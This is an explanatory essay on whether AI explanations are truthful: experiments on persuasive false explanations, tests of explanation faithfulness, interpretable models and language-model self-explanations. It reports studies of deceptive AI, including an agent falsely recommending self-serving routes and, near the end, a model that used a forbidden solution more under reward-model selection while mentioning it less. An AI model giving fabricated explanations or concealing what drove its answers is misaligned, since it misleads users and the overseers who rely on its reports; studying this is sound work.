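How much care is reasonable in an explanation depends on what the recipient could lose and whether she could discover the error herself. A bank should therefore take more care with its explanations than a music service.

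Under the requirement, explainers may leave out whatever makes no difference to the recipient's purpose, use a rough approximation if they say where it fails, and begin with the reason most useful to her. They may argue that the decision was right, as long as they don't present the argument as an account of how the system reached it. They may keep a detail secret if they say they are withholding something and don't give a false reason in its place. They may try to persuade her if she would still be persuaded after learning how they chose what to tell her.

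## How easily do false explanations persuade people?

Several experiments have tested how readily people believe false explanations, but they differ in what was false. In some, it was the account of how a system decided, as when a bank tells an applicant it refused her because her industry is declining, though its formula ignores industry. In others, it was the argument that an answer was right, such as a case for believing a made-up headline. People can check an argument against what they know about the world, but they usually can't check an account of a system because they can't see inside it.

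### Empty reasons

In a 1978 study, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues tested a reason that was true but empty. Someone approached people at a copying machine and asked to go first. Some people heard no reason, some heard that the person was in a rush, and some heard only that the person had to make copies. When the favour was small, the empty reason worked about as well as the real one and better than none. When the person had more pages to copy, the empty reason worked no better than none. Langer thought people had complied without thinking. Valerie Folkes's partial replication in 1985 suggested that people pay more attention to a reason's content than Langer had assumed.

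Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea again in 2019 with a program that gives nutrition advice. In their small laboratory study, people reported similar trust in the program whether its explanations were empty or real. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, cite all three studies as evidence that even poor explanations can change what people do and believe. That seems fair for small favours. But Langer's result suggests that people examine a reason more closely when agreeing would inconvenience them, and in most of the later experiments a wrong answer had almost no consequences for participants.

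### A false account of a biased model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested whether law students would trust a biased model after seeing a misleading description of it. The model predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. It relied on race and gender, although the students had all said in an earlier survey that it should ignore them. Each of 41 students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

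| What the students saw | Race and gender mentioned? | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | yes | 9.1% |
| Explanation citing race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | yes | 10% |
| Explanation citing none of these four | no | 70% |
| Explanation citing past jail terms and missed court dates | no | 88% |

The false part was the account of how the model decided. All three explanations still predicted the same output as the model in more than 97% of test cases, so they would all have scored well on fidelity. An explanation can leave out race and score this well by using stand-ins for it, such as a postcode. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the extreme case, in which two features always have the same value. If the model uses one of them, an explanation that names only the other will agree with the model every time.

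The groups had only about ten people each, so 9.1% probably means one student out of 11, and the gap between 70% and 88% is one or two people. The gap between explanations that mentioned race and gender and those that didn't is far too large to be due to chance.

The students' written comments show that they judged the model mainly by looking for race and gender in the explanation. This was a sensible approach, and it failed only because the explanation described the model wrongly. Unlike people who accept an empty reason at a copying machine, the students could not have found the fault by reading more carefully.

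Six other students could question the model with a tool that answered truthfully, for instance about how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result makes sense, because asking about race reveals what the misleading explanations left out. The tool would help less if the bank or court that wanted to hide the bias also controlled the answers.

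### True details that mislead

An explanation can have a similar effect without containing anything false. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, the American test for becoming a lawyer. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. They showed 83 people eight candidates, each with the model's prediction, and asked whether the candidate would pass.

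One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who made the model. A second group also saw the model's accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender.

People who saw the most detail followed the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, the figures were 89.3% and 75.3%. People who saw the most detail also reported more trust in the model than the group that saw the least (25.3 versus 16.8 on the study's scale), and more satisfaction with the explanation than either other group. Nobody worked out the rule, and only three people came close to working out part of it.

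The accuracy statistic is true, but it can mislead by making the model seem impressive. The model was right 93.7% of the time, but so many candidates pass that someone who predicted a pass for everybody would be right 94.8% of the time.

Correll and colleagues also claim that the extra detail made the model look fairer, but their evidence for this is weaker. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of the model's overall ethics, overall bias or fairness between the sexes. They differed only on racial fairness, which the group given the least detail rated 3.9 out of 7 and the others rated 4.8. In their written comments, 12 of the 28 people given the least detail raised a problem with race or gender, more than in either other group. The extra detail may have distracted people from these problems, or just given them more to write about.

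No group saw the actual rule, so the study can't show whether a good explanation would have exposed the bias. Lakkaraju and Bastani's results suggest that it would, since almost all the students who saw the rules their model used rejected the model. Feeling reassured by an explanation's detail is therefore a poor sign that people know what they need to know.

### Arguments for a wrong answer

In *Rethinking Explainable AI* (2025), Masters and colleagues asked 50 people to choose a route on a map that gave the travel time for each one. An AI agent then recommended a route that served its own interests and was typically longer, falsely claiming that it was better. People could change their choice afterwards.

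| Agent's explanation | Changed their choice |
|---|---|
| Long discussion of general factors | over 43% |
| Comparison with slower routes only | over 43% |
| Flattery | 18% |
| Formulas for travel time | 15% |
| None | 10.7% |

Forty-four of the 50 changed their choice at least once. Unlike the bail model's bias, the falsehood was visible to anyone who compared the times on the map. The success of the one-sided comparison also shows a risk in Miller's advice to explain by contrast, because the choice of foil can mislead. Here the agent chose foils that made its own route look good.

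The gap between 43% and 10.7% probably overstates the effect of the explanations. The agent that gave no explanation also listed the routes in a table, ranked by speed, which made it easier to see that its recommendation was poor. Participants also didn't have to drive the route. But when Masters and colleagues asked which agent people would install in their own car, 78% chose one of the two that had changed the most minds, and only 12% wanted none of them.

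Danry and colleagues tested arguments about facts. Participants rated headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received a verdict from an AI and could then revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only "true" or "false", while the other also saw a reason written by the language model GPT-3. When a verdict was wrong, the reason was an argument for a false claim about the news. Neither group was told how the AI had reached its verdicts.

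A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Most of the effect came from the verdict, but the reason clearly added to it.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that false claims may be more novel or more emotional. Another possible reason is that people who start out roughly right have more room to move away from the truth than towards it. Someone who rates a true headline at 4, for example, can move three points away from the truth but only one point towards it. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, and it doesn't show that a lie is more convincing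 than the truth to someone who has no opinion yet.

The preprint reports 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people, but about half the participants judged trivia instead of headlines. At least one trivia item seems to have been labelled the wrong way round. Flight recorders are orange, but the preprint lists "the black box in a plane is black" as true and treats the explanation that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash as deceptive. The published version, *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), reports 11,780 ratings from 589 participants. These figures match the headline group alone, so the error needn't affect the headline results.

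*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) extended the question to exam problems in subjects such as medicine, business and mathematics. Each of 205 people saw 40 questions, each with an answer and an explanation from a language model, and rated how much they would trust the answer from 1 to 7. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong, and the explanation always argued for the answer shown.

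Across all ratings, average trust was 4.75 for right answers and 4.38 for wrong ones. Fan and colleagues call trust in the two "nearly identical", but their figures for this, 4.59 and 4.53, cover only the cases in which people said they had relied on the explanation, about 65% of the total. The gap across all ratings is still small, and someone who acted on these levels of trust would accept many wrong answers. But nobody saw a wrong answer without an explanation, so the study can't show how much of the trust came from the explanation. People who don't know the answer to a medical question may give a middling rating to whatever they are told.

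### When nobody means to deceive

An explanation that isn't meant to deceive can have much the same effect when the AI's answer is wrong. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, gave researchers a more realistic test than headlines or maps. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community members assessed 48 entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw its reasons as well. Nobody designed the reasons to mislead, but some of the recommendations were wrong.

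According to an early abstract, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), people who saw GPT-4's recommendation, with or without its reasons, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than people without AI help. The reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria, where an assessor can look up the answer. On subjective criteria, people who saw the reasons followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. This is roughly what one would expect if arguments have the most influence where people can't check them.

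Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report that people made better decisions with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not the recommendations came with reasons. Adding reasons made people comply more but did not improve their decisions further. A later version seems less favourable, since Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that bare recommendations improved decisions and explained ones did not. People who saw reasons were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject, and so turned away more entries that an independent panel of experts thought should advance. The accounts differ on whether explained recommendations were better than no AI, but in both, they were no better than bare recommendations.

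Reading closely may have helped people catch GPT-4's mistakes. Mouse-tracking data showed that people who engaged more deeply with GPT-4's objective grounds for failing an entry overrode the model more often, especially when they could see its reasons. But they may instead have read closely because they already suspected a mistake.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, ran a more tightly controlled test with 320 people. Each made 20 predictions about either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw predictions from the language model GPT-4o, which were right about 70% of the time. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

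None of the explanations significantly changed how accurate people were, but people who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. Following an AI that is usually right should improve accuracy, unless people also follow it more when it is wrong. Marusich and colleagues checked this afterwards and found that much of the extra reliance came from cases in which the AI was wrong, even though people learned after every decision whether they had been correct.

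More forceful wording didn't increase the effect. Reliance in the extremely persuasive group was not significantly higher than with the prediction alone, and its members took longer to decide. A plain explanation without manipulative language can therefore still increase over-reliance. The loan trial by He and colleagues showed a similar pattern.

Explanations sometimes reduce over-reliance, as they did in work by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues that Danry and colleagues cite. This is plausible when an explanation makes an answer easier to check, as a worked solution does for a sum. An explanation of why a student will probably pass gives the reader little to check, because any plausible story about study time and absences will fit the prediction.

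### Who resists?

Expertise protected people less than one might hope. In the MIT Solve study, the extra compliance was much the same among experts and non-experts. The law students in the bail study knew the subject, and a third of those surveyed claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions, but they could not have worked out from legal knowledge which features the model used. A false explanation can therefore mislead people who know the subject but not how the particular system works. Correll and colleagues also point to research in which self-described AI experts habitually misread explanations.

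In Fan and colleagues' study, people trusted wrong answers almost as much when they relied on their own knowledge as when they relied on the explanation. The average ratings were 4.47 and 4.53 on a seven-point scale. Fan and colleagues report that knowledge helps more when the argument for an answer is false, but it mostly made people surer of right answers, which they rated at 5.76 on average when they relied on their own knowledge. Education also made little difference to trust in wrong answers. People with doctorates rated them at 4.31 on average, and people with less formal education rated them between 4.37 and 4.53. Fan and colleagues describe the less educated as the most vulnerable, but the difference is at most about a fifth of a point.

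The difficulty of the question mattered much more. People rated wrong answers at 3.69 on easy questions and 4.72 on hard ones. They trusted wrong answers less than right ones in mathematics (3.95 against 4.98), but slightly more than right ones in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76). Each subject had different questions, which may account for some of this, but it is also harder for most people to work out the right dose of a drug from first principles than to work through a logic problem unaided.

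In Danry and colleagues' study, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more when a deceptive explanation supported them. They may have been overconfident, although the study did not test their knowledge objectively. People who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether someone resists the first answer that comes to mind, were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. People who trusted AI more were more easily swayed by verdicts given without an explanation, but adding an explanation did not significantly increase this difference.

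Flawed logic made the explanations less persuasive. Danry and colleagues call an explanation valid if the verdict must be true whenever the explanation is. For example, an AI might say that a shop will close because its manager has resigned. That explanation is invalid because the shop could stay open even if she has resigned. People believed false headlines about 0.35 points less when the explanations were invalid than when they were valid. For true headlines that the AI called false, the difference was similar but not statistically significant.

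They conclude that schools should teach logical reasoning. The result makes this worth trying, but they didn't train anyone, and scores on the reflection test made no clear difference. Logic also can't expose a false premise. "We refuse everyone whose employer's industry is in decline, and yours is, so we refused you" is valid, even though the invented bank has no such rule. The misleading explanations of the bail model were also consistent sets of rules, so a student trained in logic would have found nothing wrong with them.

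### Do warnings help?

Before the law students saw any explanation, Lakkaraju and Bastani warned them that it would show only correlations, not what caused the model's outputs. Most students who saw an explanation without race and gender trusted the model anyway. The warning was accurate, but students couldn't tell from it that race was missing, and it applied equally to the explanation that did mention race.

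*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues that disclaimers can backfire. In the study, 52 participants rated short texts on finance, medicine and AI, some with a notice that the text was only general information or might be inaccurate. The position of the notice made no significant difference to how much participants said it had influenced them. One participant said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in what it had written.

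This is poor evidence that disclaimers cause overconfidence. A few comments suggest the idea, but the ratings don't establish it. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, against 3.40 for those who saw the most influential version, so it's doubtful that the ratings measure the disclaimers' influence well. Todkar also didn't set out to make the texts false, so the study couldn't show whether a warning helps people reject false ones.

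Some evidence suggests that people can be helped to avoid relying on wrong answers. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment in which Jessica Bo and colleagues gave people a language model's answers to logic questions from the law school entrance exam. Disclaimers that stayed on the screen tended to help people rely on the model when it was right and not when it was wrong. Other measures, such as highlighting where the model was uncertain, could reduce over-reliance but made people slower.

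So disclaimers may help when people can use them to decide what to check more carefully, as with a logic question they can work through again. A general notice that an explanation "may be inaccurate" helps a refused applicant much less, because it doesn't tell her which part to doubt. The most effective changes in these experiments gave people the missing information. The law students could ask about race, and Masters and colleagues' participants could see all the routes ranked by speed. Both samples were small, and neither experiment separated the effect of the added information from the effects of other changes.

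### Would people be as easily persuaded in real life?

People who say they trust a system may not act on that trust. Fan and colleagues asked people how far they would trust each answer, and Lakkaraju and Bastani asked whether they would deploy a model, though no deployment was planned. People may say yes to such questions because they think the researcher expects it. The studies by Correll and colleagues, Masters and colleagues, and Marusich and colleagues are stronger in this respect because they recorded choices. The screening of real competition entries probably comes closest to ordinary work.

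Even recorded choices are weaker evidence of persuasion when nothing depends on them. People paid a fixed sum to choose routes on a screen have little reason to question a recommendation, and they might check the travel times if real money were at stake. Fan and colleagues instead suggest that the effect might be larger in more complex settings, where people may be short of time. They call their estimates a lower bound for this reason, but offer no evidence for it. A hurried doctor might well check less than a participant with 45 minutes, but she also has training, colleagues and a responsibility to her patient.

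Most of the experiments also measured the effect immediately. Fan and colleagues looked for changes over the 40 questions and found that trust fell only slightly, from about 4.9 to 4.5, although three quarters of the answers were wrong. They also found that people who had caught several wrong answers in a row trusted the next answer much less. But they counted a wrong answer as caught whenever someone gave it a low rating, so this pattern may partly reflect people who gave low ratings throughout.

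None of these experiments gave people a false reason for a decision about themselves. An applicant who has been refused a loan has a much stronger motive to question the explanation than someone judging a stranger's exam results, and she knows her own income, debts and employment history. That knowledge would help her notice a wrong figure, but it would not help her notice a false account of how the bank used correct figures.

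## How can one check that an explanation is true of the model?

An applicant who knows her own figures still can't see how the bank used them, so someone has to compare the explanation with the model. The simplest comparison is to count how often the two agree.

### Why agreement is not enough

Lakkaraju and Bastani define fidelity as:

fidelity = 1 − average error when the explanation predicts the model's output

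For a yes-or-no decision, the error is 0 if the explanation predicts the same decision as the model and 1 if it doesn't. Fidelity is then the share of decisions that match.

Suppose a second invented lender has 100 applicants. Its model looks only at where they live, refusing everyone from district A and approving everyone from district B. Most people in A happen to be new in their jobs:

| | Under three years in job | Three years or more | Decision |
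|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 45 | 5 | All refused |
| District B | 5 | 45 | All approved |

The lender says it refuses people for having under three years in their job. This rule matches the model's decision for 45 people in each district, so its fidelity is 1 − 10/100, or 90%. Yet changing only an applicant's time in the job would never change the decision, while changing the district would reverse all 100 decisions.

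Without the ten exceptions, fidelity would be 100% and the explanation would be just as false. Lakkaraju and Bastani use a case like this, in which one feature stands in for another, to prove that even perfect fidelity can mislead. More generally, they prove that a misleading explanation with high fidelity exists roughly whenever simple rules can reconstruct the hidden feature well enough from the others. This becomes more likely as a lender records more about its applicants.

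An explanation can also have high fidelity just because most of the decisions are the same. If a bank approves 95 of 100 applicants, the rule "the bank approves everyone" has a fidelity of 95% but explains none of the refusals.

### Changing the named cause

A better test is to change the feature that the explanation names, keep everything else the same and run the model again. This exposes the false explanation about time in the job. But a decision can stay the same even when the feature counted. Under the first invented bank's formula, an applicant who scores 10 with two years in her job would score 14 with four, and the bank would still refuse her. A tester who sees only the decision, and not the score, will miss the effect.

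Changing one feature can also produce an applicant who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. A network's output for such an input may reveal little about how it treats real people. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts, within a stated tolerance, how changes to the input affect the output, and if the model's training covered inputs altered in that way.

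The second condition is sensible, but it has a drawback. If everyone in A were new in their job and nobody in B were, we could tell which feature the model used only by testing it on a kind of applicant it had never seen.

Attributions can do poorly when researchers test them by intervention. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports an experiment that altered 116 internal features of a network and compared the effects with the features' SHAP values. The size of the values correlated only weakly with the size of the effects, at about 0.26 and 0.28 in the two versions. The values did not significantly predict the direction of the effects in either version. Because the experiment tested internal features, the result may not hold for inputs such as income and debt.

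### Removing the features that supposedly matter

Other tests remove several features at once. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss two that Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced for models that classify text. Both use the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

sufficiency = probability with the full input − probability with only the named features

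comprehensiveness = probability with the full input − probability without the named features

A good explanation should have a low sufficiency score, because the features it names support the answer on their own, and a high comprehensiveness score, because the answer loses its support when those features are removed.

These tests can produce opposite results. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with a low income or heavy debt, and an applicant has both. The explanation names only her income. Here, removing a feature means replacing it with a harmless value. When everything except her low income is removed, the model still refuses her, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, a perfect result. When only her low income is removed, the model still refuses her because of the debt, so comprehensiveness is also 0, which is a failure. Both results are correct because her low income was sufficient for a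 refusal but not necessary.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue, rightly it seems, that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation should establish. The applicant with a low income and a heavy debt wants to know what to change. Comprehensiveness is the more useful test for her because it shows that a higher income alone won't help.

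Deleting words or blanking out parts of a picture also creates unnatural inputs. Sara Hooker and colleagues avoid this by removing the supposedly important features from the data and training the model again. If its performance drops sharply, the features mattered. However, retraining produces a different model. If the district lender retrained its model without the district, the new one could use time in the job instead and still reproduce 90 of the 100 decisions. The small loss would suggest that the district hardly mattered to the original model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) also point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people often use post-hoc explanations because they have no access to the model, and so can't retrain it.

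### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a check that doesn't require knowing the true causes. They studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a network's output. They replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, to see whether the maps changed. Randomising every layer destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that stays the same can't be describing what it learned.

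The maps from two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. The maps from GradCAM and the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would affect the output, did change. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided BackProp still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

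People can't reliably spot this by looking at the maps. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues randomised several of the network's layers, and maps from two other methods still showed the outline of a bird, although the signed values behind the maps no longer correlated with the original ones. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using the network, produced very similar pictures.

A map that passes the test depends on the model in some way, but it may still describe the model incorrectly. Whether a method passes may also depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that Guided BackProp passed on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Developers should therefore run the test on their own data before they reject a method or rely on it.

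*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) applies a similar idea to text. In its controlled setting, nothing should lead a model to associate any particular word or position with an answer. If an attribution method still consistently gives certain words or positions higher scores, the bias probably comes from the method.

### Predicting new decisions

One can test completeness, as Gilpin and colleagues define it, by giving people the explanation and asking them to predict new decisions.

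The test's result depends on which cases are chosen. Someone who believed the district lender's false explanation would correctly predict about 90% of decisions on a fresh sample of similar applicants, but none on applicants like the ten exceptions. A tester should therefore look for cases in which the named feature and its likely stand-ins point to different decisions. Poor predictions can also result from a true explanation that is too long or technical for people to apply.

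*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests explanations this way in 41 scenarios, including "why" and "what if" questions. An evaluator treats each explanation as a hypothesis about the model and uses it to predict what the model will do in altered situations. But the situations depend on the explanation, so an explanation made up of a few simple statements may face easier tests than a detailed one. A bank could score very well by telling applicants only that "very low incomes count against you." The benchmark therefore also scores how informative each explanation is.

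### When methods disagree

When nobody knows the true explanation, one can at least check whether several methods agree. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods and found that they often disagreed. One test used a network that predicted the risk scores of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings of the seven features were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank highly the features that the other ranked low.

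For a text classifier, most pairs of explanation methods ranked fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP, an approximate version of SHAP, had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored patches of a picture, but two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often run into such disagreements. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either resolved disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them.

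Two methods can disagree and both be right. One of the six methods, Gradient × Input, multiplies each feature's value by the change in output per unit of that feature. In the first invented bank's formula, that change is just the feature's weight. For the refused applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and two years in her job, the results are:

| Feature | Gradient × Input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
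| Income | +20 | −5 |
| Debt | −8 | +4 |
| Years in job | +4 | −6 |

The two columns differ in every sign, yet both are exactly true of the formula. Gradient × Input in effect compares her with an applicant who has zero for everything, while SHAP compares her with the average applicant. One data scientist told Krishna and colleagues that a loan refusal was trustworthy if bankruptcy counted towards it, but not if another method showed bankruptcy counting against it. That conclusion is premature unless both methods make the same comparison.

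Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between attribution methods to the methods' assumptions, such as what they compare the input with and what they treat as a missing feature. They cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties, so some disagreement is unavoidable. They recommend reporting the assumptions along with the numbers.

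Even then, a bank can't determine by calculation alone which reasons for a refusal are the "principal" ones. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for selecting the reasons in refusal notices. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in scores among groups of features and names the groups with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but leaves others open.

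Other disagreements come only from random sampling, which LIME and approximate versions of SHAP both use. Martens and colleagues warn that two SHAP runs on the same credit decision can produce different sets of important features. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. A tester should therefore run each method several times before comparing it with another.

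Reputation is a poor basis for choosing an explanation method. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on artificial and real tables of data, found that no method was best in all conditions. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a reason to investigate. This is reasonable, but agreement is not proof. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, both alter the input, so they could easily be wrong in the same way.

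### Simple and detailed explanations

To judge a method along the whole trade-off between simplicity and completeness, as Gilpin and colleagues recommend, a tester could limit explanations to one feature, then three, then ten, and measure each time how often they correctly predict the effect of changing an input. Suppose two methods score as follows:

| Features allowed | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
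| 1 | 70% | 60% |
| 3 | 74% | 85% |
| 10 | 76% | 97% |

A bank that tested only the shortest explanations would choose P, although Q is far better for a developer who can read ten features. By testing longer explanations too, the bank could also measure how much less accurate the explanation in an applicant's letter would be if it mentioned only one feature instead of three.

The comparison is useful only if it measures the right thing. If the tester had measured fidelity, the district lender's false rule about time in the job would have looked excellent for such a short explanation. The true explanation, "we refused you because you live in district A", is just as short, so the lender can't justify the false one by a need for simplicity.

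### What an outsider can verify

Most of these tests require running the model on new inputs, and some require its parameters or training data. A refused applicant usually can't run them, because they have only a single decision and the letter they received.

*Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) examines what people could find out by collecting many decisions and explanations. It proves that an outsider can detect a hidden feature if two cases differ only in that feature and get different decisions. For example, if the district lender approved one applicant and refused another whose record was identical except for the address, the address must have made the difference. Such pairs may be rare, but an organisation that gathered thousands of letters would be more likely to find one than a single applicant would.

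Schneider and colleagues also prove that outsiders can't detect every lie. If a system always swapped the labels "cat" and "dog" and gave explanations to match, nobody could catch it without knowing something about the animals. Detectors trained on labelled examples of honest and altered explanations could exceed 80% accuracy. But the researchers had created the deceptions themselves by hiding certain words or adding noise, and a real deceiver might use other methods.

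They also suggest training several substitute models on the published decisions and checking whether the official explanations look unusual compared with those of the substitutes. But a substitute can make the same decisions for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models can agree in their predictions and still have different SHAP explanations. An unusual explanation is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of deception.

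Outsiders can check much more if the lender lets them submit test applications, because they can create the pairs they need, as an auditor would. But people who control a model or its explanation method can manipulate explanations to hide what the model relies on.

### Using a readable model instead

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) recommends using models that people can read, which would avoid much of this checking. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, one could discard the model and use the explanation. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and readers can't tell in which cases.

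An explanation may also match the model's outputs while using different features. Rudin gives the example of an investigation of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica. Its journalists fitted a simple formula to the tool's scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the journalists made the same kind of mistake as someone who believes the rule about time in the job.

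Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. She says simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features, as credit records do. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Using so many factors also leaves more room for typing errors. If staff got 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one mistake.

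In a project on electrical faults in New York, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team could read the results, which helped it find errors in the data and improve the predictions significantly. Rudin suspects that companies prefer opaque models partly because few customers would pay for three simple rules.

Her claim that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations that try to imitate the whole model. "An income of 48 would have been enough" can be completely true without replacing the model, because it describes only one application. The bank can confirm it by running that application again with an income of 48.

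Readable models don't always help people either. Krishna and colleagues cite a finding by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language-processing networks, defends post-hoc methods as more adaptable and notes that they are useful in legal proceedings, where someone may have to explain a model after the fact.

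Rudin's proposal is harder to apply to images and text. She accepts that deep networks have greatly improved computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but she thinks designers can build some of it in without losing accuracy. Researchers are now trying to do the same for language models, as in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

The replies are much less convincing for credit decisions. A lender can train a readable model alongside a complex one and compare their errors. Rudin, who has worked on financial risk, says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that requires a completely opaque model. A readable model can still be unfair. The district lender's model is a single rule that refuses people because of where they live, but anyone allowed to read it would see that immediately.

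## Do language models give the real reasons for their answers?

A credit model only gives a score, so someone has to add a method that explains it. But people can ask a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, why it gave an answer, and it will nearly always reply in clear and sensible prose. This reply, called a self-explanation, needs no extra software, but it comes from the system whose behaviour is in question.

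### How a model comes to explain itself

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, a large network turns all the text so far into probabilities for what comes next. The finished text shows the tokens but not the calculation that selected them.

Some models, called reasoning models, write out steps before they answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. A model can also write an explanation of its answer afterwards, when a user asks for one.

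Suppose a bank uses a language model instead of a formula to decide on loan applications. Our applicant's file also contains a branch manager's note: "I'd turn this one down." The model refuses the loan and writes that her income of 40 is too low. If it wrote this reason before refusing, the reason was part of the input to the decision and may have contributed to it. But the note was also part of the input, and it could have affected the decision directly or led the model to pick out the low income. If the model wrote the reason after refusing, the reason can't have contributed to the decision. The model wrote a reason that fitted the file and the refusal, and a different model could have written the same one.

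Language models learn from human writing what reasons sound like. A model that has processed many school textbooks can describe adding two numbers by carrying digits, whether or not its network does anything similar. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can misdescribe how they calculate, though its experiments also found some accurate self-reports. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) don't accept a model's description of its own "creative" writing process as introspection, but they do accept a case in which a model correctly inferred its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is.

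Users often don't see a model's computation or its full reasoning trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries of their models' reasoning. A summary can leave out a reason that the trace contains.

### Training for approval

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on people's preferences. People score its responses, or a second model called a reward model predicts their scores, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores are based on the response, not the computation behind it, so a false explanation of an answer can score as high as a true one if it reads well, and higher if the truth would look bad.

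Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, set up such a conflict. They gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, algebra problems and a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solution. They sampled up to 16 responses to each problem and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that mentioned using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

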